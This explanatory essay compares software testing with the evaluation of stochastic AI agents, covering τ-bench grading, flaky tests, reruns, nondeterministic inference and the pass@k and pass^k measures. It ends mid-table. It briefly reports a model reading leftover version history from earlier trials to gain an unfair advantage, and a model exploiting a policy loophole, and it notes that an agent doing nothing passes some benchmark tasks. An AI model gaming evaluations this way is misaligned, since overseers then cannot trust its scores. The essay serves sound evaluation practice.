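# What software testing practice transfers to specifying stochastic AI agents

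## What does a software test assume, and how is an AI agent evaluated?

Software testing means running a program on selected inputs and checking the results. Programmers test to find faults before users do and to make sure that a later change has not broken something that used to work. An AI agent is a language model together with the program that lets it call tools and act over many steps, for example to look up an order, write to a database or send an email. Engineers call agents stochastic because the model picks its words partly by chance, so an agent given the same request twice may take different steps and reach a different outcome.

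People who build agents have borrowed much of their vocabulary, and often their habits, from software testing. Whether a habit still works for agents depends on the assumptions behind it, which are easiest to see in the smallest kind of test.

### What an ordinary test does

A unit test checks one piece of a program, such as a function, on its own. Suppose a shop limits refunds with a function that takes the amount a customer paid and the amount they requested, and returns the smaller. A unit test for this function takes three lines.

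```
paid, requested = 40, 55
refund = allowed_refund(paid, requested)
assert refund == 40
```

The first line sets the input and the second calls the function. The third is the assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. If the function returns 55, the assertion is false and the test fails. In *Testing Overview*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, Bender gives a similar test for a calculator (2 minus 5 must equal −3) and says that every automated test looks much like it at the core.

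Each test covers one input, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. MIT's *Reading 2* (2025), from its course on software construction, notes that multiplying two 32-bit numbers already allows 2^64 combinations. The course teaches students to divide the inputs into groups on which the program should behave alike, then test one from each group as well as the values on the boundaries. For the refund function, that means testing a request below the payment, one above it and one equal to it. These inputs must be chosen carefully because software fails abruptly. A famous fault in the Pentium processor, for example, affected about one division in nine billion. When an input does trigger a fault, the failure tends to arrive "always in the same way, without probabilistic variation", whereas an agent can fail on one run and succeed on the next with an identical input.

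A test suite is a collection of tests, used mainly once the program already works. A regression occurs when a change breaks behaviour that used to be right. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reading 3*, an older version of the same course text, defines regression testing as running all the tests after every change. It advises programmers who fix a bug to add a test to the suite with the input that exposed the bug. Google's *Testing for Reliability* likens the suite that builds up over the years to "a gallery of rogue bugs".

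Continuous integration automates this routine. Every programmer merges new work into the shared code at least once a day, and a server builds the program and runs the suite on each merge. Martin Fowler writes in *Continuous Integration* (2024) that a single failing test fails the build, and that "99.9% green is still red". There is some evidence that this practice helps. Bender recounts that at one point in 2005, more than 80% of releases of Google's search server contained bugs that affected users, and the releases had to be rolled back. The team began to require tests with every change and to run them continuously, and within a year emergency releases had halved. This is a company's account of one team, with no comparison group, but the number of changes was at a record high that year, so the drop can't be explained by the team shipping less.

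Tests also serve as a specification, a description of what the program must do. Google uses the word for unit tests, but they are a specification only in a narrow sense, because they give worked examples instead of covering every permitted input. A machine can run these examples, so a test that no longer matches the program fails the next time it runs, whereas a sentence in a manual can go out of date without anyone noticing. Writing the examples also exposes gaps in the written description, such as whether a refund function should accept a request for zero. MIT OpenCourseWare gives this as one reason to write tests before the code.

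### The assumptions behind it

The three-line test depends on repeatable behaviour. According to Bender, Google's engineers value speed and determinism most in a test suite, so their "small" tests must run in a single process and may not use the network, read the disk or pause. Determinism is therefore partly something engineers create by excluding whatever varies. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, write that traditional software gives the same output for the same input and that agents do not. This slightly overstates how deterministic traditional software is, but the difference is real, because a tester can replace the network with a stand-in and still be testing the program, whereas an agent with its model replaced is no longer the same agent.

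The test also needs a known correct answer, since someone had to know that the right refund was 40. Ordinary tests can accept more than one answer. In one of MIT's exercises, a function picks a random number from a set, and the test only requires the result to be a member of the set. That works because membership is easy to state. An agent's reply to an angry customer can be right in many different wordings, and no short rule lists them. Huo and colleagues call correctness in such cases "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the tester has to judge a spread of answers instead of comparing one answer with one value, as a unit test does.

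Software testers tend to judge a test by a single run because they assume the result is repeatable. If the function returned 40 today, it will return 40 tomorrow, so a second run adds nothing. When an agent's behaviour varies between runs, a single pass or failure shows only that the outcome is possible.

Finally, programmers expect a failed test to lead them to a fault in the code. When a unit test fails, the bug is most likely in the module it tests. When a test of several modules together fails, the bug could be in any of them, which is why MIT recommends both kinds of test. Continuous integration narrows the search further, because the latest merge probably caused the failure. An agent's failure is harder to trace. Huo and colleagues describe how one flawed step early in a run can cause problems dozens of steps later without producing an error when it occurs. Even an engineer who finds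 that step may see only a flawed model output, with no faulty line of code to fix, and new instructions or further training might or might not change that output.

### The parts of an agent evaluation

Developers call a test of an AI system an evaluation, or eval. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, defines the parts of an eval. A task gives the agent one job to do and states what counts as success. A trial is one attempt at that job, and developers run several because results vary. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of what the agent did. It can be code, another language model or a person, and one task may have several graders. The trace is the complete record of a trial, including messages, tool calls and their results. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. An evaluation harness is the software that sets up the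 tasks, runs the trials, applies the graders and adds up the scores.

Most of these terms have a counterpart in ordinary software testing. A task corresponds to a test case, a grader to an assertion, and a harness to a test runner. A trial has no counterpart, because programmers seldom needed a word for repeated runs of a function that returns the same result every time.

Distinguishing the trace from the outcome matters because a language model can produce a confirmation whether or not anything has happened. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's final message is that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

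Some software testing rules apply unchanged to agents. Bender asks that each test set up and clean up its own environment, and Anthropic asks the same of each trial. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Other rules are less strict for agents. Anthropic separates capability evals, which should start with a low pass rate and give a team something to work towards, from regression evals, which check that the agent still handles what it used to handle. Regression evals should pass at "nearly" 100%, whereas Fowler's continuous integration requires every test to pass.

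### One task from τ-bench

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks on which developers compare systems. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for customer-service agents, and its name stands for tool, agent and user. Its retail half simulates a shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and gives the agent 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. The other half concerns an airline.

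The agent receives a written policy that requires it to confirm the customer's identity by email address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer provides a user ID. Before making any change, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes. It may use the exchange tool only once per order, so it must first find out every item the customer wants to exchange.

A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. In the first retail task, the customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange two items from a delivered order: a mechanical keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with RGB lighting, he will accept one without lighting. The script also describes Rossi as attentive to detail and wanting to settle everything at once.

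Yao and colleagues print a complete trial with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. The customer first mentions a couple of exchanges and declines to give an email address, so the agent identifies the account by name and zip code. After the customer describes the keyboard, the agent looks up the order and the stock, reports that the RGB version is unavailable, and offers an unlit keyboard at $269.16 or one with a white backlight at $244.91. The customer chooses the unlit one and confirms. The agent then calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone, and the order's status changes from "delivered" to "exchange requested".

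The customer then brings up the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable model, gets the customer's confirmation again and calls the tool a second time. The tool returns an error because the order no longer counts as delivered. The agent passes the case to a human colleague with a note saying the order's status is "delivered", which is wrong because the agent's first call had changed it.

Grading takes no account of how polite or plausible any of this was. The task comes with a hidden annotation of the correct action: one exchange call covering both items. The harness compares the database that this action would produce with the one the trial left behind. The expected database has two items exchanged and $16.63 due back to the customer's card. The actual one has a single exchange and $3.17. In symbols, the score is

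r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information that the task requires, which the harness checks by searching for exact strings. Rossi's task requires none, so the second factor is 1 and the score is 0 × 1 = 0. In another task the customer wants to know the possible savings, and the agent's messages must include "54.04" and "41.64".

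This design lets the agent word its replies freely and look things up in any order, but it works only if the script permits exactly one right outcome. Without the clause about the backlight, the customer might pick either keyboard, and a faultless agent could end with a database that does not match. To find ambiguous scripts, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those that the agent rarely or never passed. They still missed some faults. In one round, GPT-4o failed 40 of the 115 retail tasks, and four of those failures came from typing errors or ambiguities in the scripts.

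A matching database is also imperfect evidence that the agent behaved correctly. An agent that makes the right change without asking the customer to confirm it has broken the policy but still scores 1. When the correct response is to refuse, an agent can pass by doing nothing, because the database should stay unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found errors in the answer keys of a successor, τ²-bench, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for real ones. The latest version, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, keeps the basic method. It corrects many of the old tasks and adds a banking domain in which success still depends on making the right changes to a database.

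### A refund agent, specified and measured

A hypothetical agent handles refunds for an online shop under two rules: it must verify the customer's identity before acting, and it may never refund more than the customer paid. In one task, a customer who paid $40 for a kettle asks for $55, saying the delivery was late. A check of the final database would reveal a $55 refund, but it would not show whether the agent verified the customer before or after issuing it. A grader has to read the trace to determine the order.

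Anthropic's example evaluation for a similar agent checks that the refund went through and that the agent made the required tool calls, including identity verification, and uses a language model to judge whether the agent showed empathy. Anthropic also warns against requiring a particular sequence of calls, because agents often find valid routes that the designers had not thought of. This is good advice for most of what an agent does, but not for the identity rule, which requires the steps to happen in a particular order.

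Specifying an agent means saying what it must do, and measuring it means finding out how often it does so. The two rules are a specification, while a finding that the refund agent overpaid in three trials out of 200 would be a measurement. The difference is easy to miss in a unit test, because the same assertion states the requirement and checks it, and the code is assumed to either always pass or always fail. An agent can pass in some trials and fail in others. If it overpaid in three out of 200, the requirement would still be that it never overpays, and someone would have to decide whether the shop can accept that failure rate.

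OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) treats specifying and measuring as separate steps. To specify a system, technical staff and experts in the business write down its purpose and collect dozens of example inputs with the outputs they want. This collection is already most of an evaluation suite, and in practice one suite often serves both steps, because its tasks and graders define success and running it gives the success rate. Anthropic recommends writing evals early for this reason. Two engineers can read the same document and interpret an edge case differently, such as whether a refund agent may deal with a customer's spouse, but whoever writes the eval task for that case has to decide.

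Anything the graders overlook can drop out of the specification unnoticed. When Yao and colleagues deleted the written policy from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks. Common sense was apparently enough for most of what the retail tasks checked, so the retail score is a poor measure of whether an agent follows the policy. Graders can also reject behavior that may be acceptable. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. The answer key counted this as a failure, though whether it was one depends on what the airline wanted.

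Other software engineering practices also apply to specification. In test-driven development, the programmer first writes a test that fails, then writes only the code needed to make it pass. Design by contract states what each component may assume, what it must deliver and what it must keep true throughout. Under such a contract, a refund tool could reject any amount above the payment, whatever the agent requested. Property-based testing replaces the single example with a statement about every input in a class, such as that no refund exceeds its payment. A program then generates inputs to search for one that violates the statement.

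## Is an inconsistent agent the same problem as a flaky test?

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others although nobody has changed the code. Huo and colleagues compare inconsistent agents to flaky tests. But a flaky test is usually a fault in the measurement, whereas an agent that completes a task on Monday and fails it on Tuesday may be behaving just as it would with customers. The usual remedies for a flaky test are to clean up the environment, replace the unpredictable part with a stand-in, set the test aside, or run it again. With an inconsistent agent, some of these would hide the failures that the team is trying to find.

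### What makes ordinary tests flaky

In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014), Luo, Hariri and colleagues read 201 code changes that had probably fixed flaky tests in 51 open-source projects. They found the changes by searching project histories for "intermit" and "flak", so the sample includes only tests that somebody noticed and repaired. They could identify the cause in 161 cases. The most common, with 74 cases, was a test that didn't wait properly for an operation it had started. One test for the database HBase started a server, paused for two seconds and checked that the server was online, so it failed whenever the server took longer to respond. The developers replaced the pause with a call that waits for the response. In another 32 cases, parts of a program running at the same time interfered with each other, and in 19 the result depended on the order in which the tests ran.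 Randomness caused only four cases and floating-point arithmetic three, although both are among the main reasons why a language model's output varies.

The best-known figures on how often tests are flaky come from Google. Micco (2016) reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result and almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. A typical project had around 1,000 tests, so its engineers could expect about 15 misleading failures each time they ran them all. When a passing test began to fail, a flaky test was involved 84% of the time. Listfield (2017), in *Where do our flaky tests come from?*, counted about 63,000 flaky tests among 4.2 million, or 1.5%. This count included only tests that had a flaky run within a single week, which probably explains much of the difference from Micco's 16%. Larger tests were flaky far more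 often, with 14% of the tests that engineers had labelled large being flaky that week, compared with 0.5% of the small ones. An agent evaluation involves a model, tools, a database and a simulated customer, so it is closer to a large test than to a small one.

Whether a test is flaky can depend on the project it runs in as well as on the test itself. In *Cross-Project Flakiness*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 649 projects in OpenStack, a family of cloud-computing programs that share many tests. They found 1,535 flaky tests that affected more than one project, and 1,105 that were flaky in some projects and stable in others. The main reasons for the inconsistency were timing conflicts in continuous integration, differences in how projects built their software, and mismatched versions of the components they relied on.

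### From "is it flaky?" to "how flaky is it?"

Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, give a formal definition. Run a test n times on the same code and write r_i = 1 if run i passes and 0 if it doesn't. The test is flaky if

0 < r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n < n,

that is, if at least one run passes and at least one fails. This works well enough for finding bad tests, but it makes the label depend on how long someone keeps looking. An agent that succeeds in 90% of trials would earn the label about two times in three after ten trials, and almost always after fifty. By then the label says very little, because an agent that succeeds in 10% of trials would earn it just as often.

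Some engineers also stopped using a yes-or-no label for ordinary tests. In *From Start-ups to Scale-ups* (2018), Harman and O'Hearn drew on their experience at Facebook (now Meta) to propose that researchers assume all tests are flaky. Facebook began using a measure built on that assumption the same year. Its *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) defines a test's score as the probability that it fails on a version of the code on which it could have passed if retried enough times.

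The model behind the score has two unknowns. The first, p_b, is the probability that the code or a service it relies on is in a bad state, in which case the test always fails. The second, p_f, is the probability that the test fails although nothing is wrong, and this is the flakiness score. Suppose that the system retries a failed test once. There are three possible results:

- The test passes at once, with probability (1 − p_b)(1 − p_f).
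- It fails and then passes, with probability (1 − p_b) × p_f × (1 − p_f).
- It fails twice, with probability p_b + (1 − p_b) × p_f².

If p_b is 2% and p_f is 10%, these come to 88.2%, 8.8% and 3.0%. About a third of the double failures would be false alarms. Facebook's software finds the values of p_b and p_f that best fit the history of passes and failures, without extra test runs. Facebook also found that engineers could not get the score below a certain level by improving a test. That level was well under 1% for unit tests but as high as 10% for some frameworks that test a whole product at once.

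The same arithmetic would work for an agent, but p_f would mean something else. Facebook treats a failure as noise if a retry could have passed, which is reasonable when the program does the same thing each time and only its surroundings vary. Suppose the refund agent pays the kettle customer $55 instead of $40 in one trial out of ten. A retry would usually pass, so Facebook's model would count the overpayment as flakiness in the test, even though the agent did overpay.

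### Why an agent's results vary

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same text every time, but most services still return different texts.

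*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this remaining variation to rounding. Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the exact sum, 1,253.4, has too many digits to store. Rounding makes the order of a sum matter. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. When Thinking Machines shuffled the same eight numbers 10,000 times and added them up after each shuffle, it got 102 different totals.

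When a language model generates text, the order of additions normally doesn't depend on which core of the graphics processor (GPU) finishes first, although many engineers had assumed that was why the order varied. Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would give the same answers each time.

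The set of requests, however, keeps changing. To use its hardware efficiently, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can add one request's numbers from beginning to end. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and then adds their partial totals. This changes the order of addition, which may change the last digits of the result. Usually the text stays the same, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then generates the rest of the text from a different token. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so the change looks random to any one user.

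Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights, at temperature 0. It got 80 different completions, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

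The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. After Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations that involve such sums, all 1,000 completions were identical. The fixed order rules out some faster arrangements, so the software runs more slowly. In a timing test on a much smaller model, with one GPU answering 1,000 requests, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55 and an improved one took 42. These times are preliminary, because the company had made little effort to optimise the new code. The remedy also requires control of the server, so it isn't available to developers who use a model through a provider's ordinary service.

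Even where it is available, this kind of determinism mainly helps with debugging, because an engineer can reproduce a failure at will. It doesn't make the agent more reliable. With everything else fixed, a deterministic agent would score either 0% or 100% on repeated runs of a task, and that result might reverse if a customer phrased the request differently.

The model's environment also varies between trials, as websites, prices and stock levels change. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* mentions that pass rates seem to shift with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though the company has not measured this formally. Simulated customers, like those in τ-bench, vary as well. If Yusuf Rossi had described both of his exchanges at the start, the agent that failed his task might have passed it.

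Finally, a provider can replace or adjust the model behind a service. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) advise developers to retest an agent after any change to its parts, including a model update. Developers who aren't told about an update have no cue to retest. Unlike the other causes, an update changes the probabilities of the agent's outcomes, so trials from before and after it describe different agents. Distinguishing such a change from chance variation requires a statistical test.

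### Which variation to remove and which to measure

Huo and colleagues write that when an agent fails, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a genuine defect, "a sampling artifact" or a condition of the environment. Treating sampling artifacts as a separate category is doubtful for an agent that deals with customers. If random sampling leads the agent to overpay, the customer still receives the money, so the failure is no more excusable for being random. Failures caused by the test environment are different, because that environment may have faults that no customer will encounter.

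Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, starts from Harman and O'Hearn's assumption and draws a useful distinction between two kinds of flakiness. In the first, repeated runs of a test are independent and have fixed odds, like throws of the same die, so statistics can estimate the odds. In the second, something carries over from one run to the next or changes in between. For example, anyone who types 1+1 into a calculator twice without clearing it has entered 1+11+1, and the second result is wrong for a reason unrelated to chance. Böhme recommends removing the second kind by starting every run from exactly the same state, which virtual machines make possible.

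A team runs an agent evaluation to learn how likely the model is to make each choice. Anything left over from an earlier trial is a defect in the harness. It can raise a score, as when Claude read the version history from earlier trials. It can also lower one, and Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data or exhausted memory can make several trials fail together. Ten failures may then have a single cause, and a team that counts them as ten independent results will be much too confident that the agent is bad.

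Computing resources are harder to classify. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical tasks that agents carry out on the command line, recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran it in six configurations, ranging from one that shut a trial down as soon as it exceeded the recommendation to one with no limit. The model, the tasks and the rest of the harness stayed the same. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than under the strictest configuration (p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time), and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

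The configurations in between suggest that crashes don't account for the 6-point difference in the agent's success rate. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut the errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was within the noise (p = 0.40), because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the limit further cut errors by only another 1.6 points, yet success rose by almost 4, because the extra memory let the agent try things that had been impossible before. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, for example, some AI models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science. Under a tight limit, the machine runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution, whereas an agent that programs the mathematics from scratch can complete the task.

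Most of the 6-point gap therefore came from making the tasks easier, and a smaller part, if any, from repairing a defect. Anthropic recommends setting a memory limit high enough to allow brief peaks in use but low enough that scores don't rise. It found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming problems, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points between models until evaluators document and match their configurations.

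Variation from batch size and simulated customers can also be attributed to either the harness or the agent. If a shop will run its refund agent on a busy shared server, the evaluation should include the variation caused by server load, because customers will experience it. An engineer trying to reproduce a particular failure would want to turn that variation off. The agent should also cope with a simulated customer who phrases the request in a new way, as real customers do, but if the simulated customer forgets the script and asks for the wrong item, the fault is in the harness.

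### What happens to the usual remedies

Isolating tests from each other carries over to agents almost unchanged. Luo and colleagues found that developers had fixed 74% of order-dependent tests by cleaning up state the tests shared. Giving each agent trial a fresh database and file system likewise keeps one trial from affecting the next, without removing the agent's own variation.

Mocking carries over only in part. A mock has the same interface as the real component but returns replies the tester wrote in advance. Kohl and colleagues, from BMW and Amazon Web Services, mock the language model. In one of their tests, a driver asks an assistant for winter tyres. Scripted replies replace the model's during the greeting and vehicle check, and then the real model takes over. The test passes if the trace shows that the agent looked up the available appointments and booked the right one, with "install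 winter tires" as the reason.

The first half of this test, which uses scripted replies, can reveal a broken tool, a lost piece of conversation history or a wrongly formatted call, and it does so quickly, cheaply and in the same way every time. It can't reveal a bad decision by the model, because the tester has made all the decisions. For the refund agent, a mock could order a $55 refund on a $40 kettle to check that the payment tool refuses it, but this wouldn't show how often the real model would order such a refund. The trace check in the second half does test the model's choice, but only in that one trial. Replaying a recorded trace has the same limitation as a mock, because the model's replies are already fixed. It also stops working as soon as the new code does something that the recording doesn't contain. Kohl and colleagues report that the approach made failures easier to trace and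 tests quicker to write, but these are impressions from their own projects, without a measured comparison.

Quarantine means taking a flaky test out of the set that can block a release. At Google, a tool automatically quarantines a test that becomes too flaky and files a bug report so that someone will repair it. Micco admits that this "could easily mask a real race condition", a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. In the ordinary software that Luo and colleagues sampled, 24% of the fixes for flaky tests changed the program, with or without changing the test, and 94% of those removed a bug from the program. Lam, Godefroid and colleagues also warn, in *Root Causing Flaky Tests in a Large-Scale Industrial Setting*, that ignoring flaky test failures "can be dangerous".

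Quarantining every agent task with mixed results would remove the most informative tasks. If an agent always passes 80 of 100 tasks and passes the other 20 in 70% of trials, its average success rate is 94%. Quarantining those 20 would raise the rate to 100% without helping the customers who make those kinds of request. Some agent tasks do deserve quarantine, but mixed results are a poor way to identify them. In Anthropic's experience, when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task itself is most often broken. This is often the reverse of ordinary testing, where a consistent failure points to a fault in the program and an intermittent one casts doubt on the test.

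The most common remedy for a flaky test is to rerun it after a failure and accept a pass. When Luo and colleagues wrote, Google reran a failing test ten times and labelled it flaky if any of those runs passed. Engineers could also mark a test so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. Facebook's engineers likewise trusted a pass but took a failure as "merely a hint to run the test again", though they said they had no good theoretical explanation for this. The habit makes practical sense for deterministic code. If the program does the same thing on every run, a single pass shows that it can handle the input, and the earlier failure probably came from something outside it.

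An agent's single pass gives no such assurance. If the agent succeeds in 70% of trials, it fails three in a row with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so under the three-failures rule the task passes 97.3% of the time. The test report would be green almost every day even though three in ten customers got the wrong result. With ten attempts, an agent that succeeds only 30% of the time would pass 97.2% of the time. Reruns make sense if the finished product can also try several times and recognise a good result, as a programming agent can when it has reliable tests to run. A refund agent usually gets one attempt, and trying again doesn't recover money it has already refunded by mistake.

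A team may still need to repeat a trial that the harness spoiled, for instance because the network went down. It should do so only if it recorded a fault in the harness, because repeating only the failed trials can raise the score but never lower it. A recorded crash also needs checking, since the agent may have caused it. On Terminal-Bench, some agents ran out of memory because of what they had chosen to install, and most of the trials that crashed under the strictest limit would have failed anyway. Excluding all of those trials would have overstated the agent's performance.

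## What do pass@k and pass^k say about reliability?

A team that reruns a failed test until it passes finds out whether an agent can succeed at least once. A shop that lets an agent issue refunds needs to know whether it succeeds every time. Researchers have a measure for each question. If an agent attempts a task k times, pass@k is the probability that at least one trial succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. Both are averages over tasks. On a single task where each trial succeeds independently with probability p,

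pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent succeeds in 70% of trials, its chance of succeeding at least once in three trials (pass@3) is 97.3%, but its chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3) is 34.3%. The pass@3 figure is the same one that made three retries seem reassuring for a flaky test.

### Where the measures came from

Pass@k comes from research on models that write code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) credits it to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and adds the method of estimating it that most researchers now use. Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 hand-written problems, each with unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts. With that many attempts, even a very unlikely success has a reasonable chance of occurring.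 On one problem, a single attempt had a 0.5% chance of passing the tests, which gives 100 attempts a 39% chance of producing at least one correct program.

That is only useful if something can pick out the correct program. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex that they had trained further, and it solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the unit tests to choose among the attempts, but only 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, so most of the benefit of the extra attempts disappeared without the tests.

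Pass@k therefore suits the same agents as reruns do, such as a programming agent with good tests. It also suits an assistant whose user reads several drafts and keeps one. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024 because customer service needs consistency. GPT-4o succeeded in more than 60% of trials on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Those scores are now out of date, but later models still show a gap between the two measures.

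Tuning an agent for one measure can also make it worse on the other. For a small version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt but 0.8 for 100 attempts, because a higher temperature produces more varied programs and only one of them has to work. That variety doesn't help a refund agent that has to get every case right.

### Estimating them from a few trials

Nobody knows p, so evaluators run each task n times and count the successes, c. The obvious estimate of pass^k is (c/n)^k, but it is too high on average. A better method asks what fraction of all possible groups of k trials contains only successes. Writing C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k trials from n, the estimates for one task are

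pass^k ≈ C(c,k) / C(n,k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k).

The second formula subtracts the fraction of groups that contain only failures. Evaluators then average the results over all tasks.

Suppose the refund agent succeeds in six of eight trials and the shop wants to estimate pass^3. Of the 56 ways to choose three of the eight trials, 20 include only successes, so the estimate is 20/56 = 0.357. Drawing three trials one at a time without replacement gives the same result, 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6. Cubing the success rate gives 6/8 × 6/8 × 6/8 = 0.422, which is higher because it puts each trial back before the next draw. One lucky success can then count two or three times, as if the agent had repeated it.

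Six successes out of eight don't prove that an agent's true success rate is 75%, the rate at which pass^3 would be 0.422. If many teams each ran eight trials of an agent with a true rate of 75%, some would see five successes and others seven or eight. Their estimates from the group-counting formula would average 0.422, because every group of three trials has a p^3 chance of containing only successes. Their estimates from (c/n)^3 would average 0.473, which is too high, because cubing exaggerates the lucky results more than it shrinks the unlucky ones.

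A single estimate can be imprecise even if the estimator is right on average. Seeing seven successes instead of six would raise the figure a team reports from 0.357 to 0.625.

Chen and colleagues found that the obvious formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, errs in the other direction, giving consistently low estimates even when the number of trials n is more than five times k. The error shrinks as n grows, so a model can appear better just because someone sampled it more often.

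### What the average hides

One agent succeeds 75% of the time on every task. Another always succeeds on three-quarters of its tasks and always fails on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 75%, so most leaderboards would show them as equal. The first agent has a pass^4 of 0.75^4 = 0.32 and a pass@4 of 0.996, while the second scores 0.75 on both.

If a shop can reliably check the results, the inconsistent agent is better, since it would solve almost any task within four attempts. Otherwise, the shop would probably prefer the agent with fixed strengths. Both agents would fail a quarter of customers, assuming customers bring the various tasks equally often. The difference in their pass^4 scores reflects whether failures are confined to particular tasks, not how many customers each agent serves. If an agent always fails at exchanges that involve two payment cards, the shop can send those to a person,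 but it can't do that with failures that could happen on any request. An inconsistent agent may also give different answers to two customers with the same claim, which is hard to defend to the one who was refused.

The example also shows why pass^k has to be calculated task by task. Raising the average pass rate to the fourth power would give 0.32 for both agents, which is far too low for the one that passes the same three-quarters of its tasks every time.

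### Ten runs of the same evaluation

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of this variation. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in which an agent must fix a reported fault in real software and unit tests check the result. It tested three models with downloadable weights: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for programming; and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran inside two agent programs, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0. Each of the 12 resulting configurations attempted all 500 problems ten times, producing 60,000 traces.

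Most published results come from a single run through a benchmark. In this study, the gap between the best and worst of ten runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% with nothing changed between runs. A developer who compared those two runs could have reported a 3.6-point improvement. Two typical runs differ by less than the best and worst of ten, but the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical run falls from the average, was still as high as 1.8 points. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported gain of two or three points may be noise.

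In all six pairings of model and agent program, scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended setting. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview's score also fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2's stayed about the same. An engineer who sets the temperature to 0 to make an evaluation repeatable may therefore measure a weaker agent without getting a steadier score.

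The researchers compared pairs of traces to find the first token that differed. It usually came within the first 1% of the trace. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was the fifth token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair of Qwen3-32B trials at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical. The task was to add a method to the part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. In one trial, the model then wrote that it would search for the relevant class, guessed which file contained it, and eventually inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file. In the other, it wrote that it would check Django's source code, searched a whole directory, and fixed the problem.

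This pair shows how a trivial difference in wording can change the result, but not how often it does. Nearly all traces diverge early, but most tasks have the same outcome on every run. The table gives the scores for two of the agents. Its last column shows what pass^5 would be if each agent had the same chance of success on every task.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass@1 to the fifth power |
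|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
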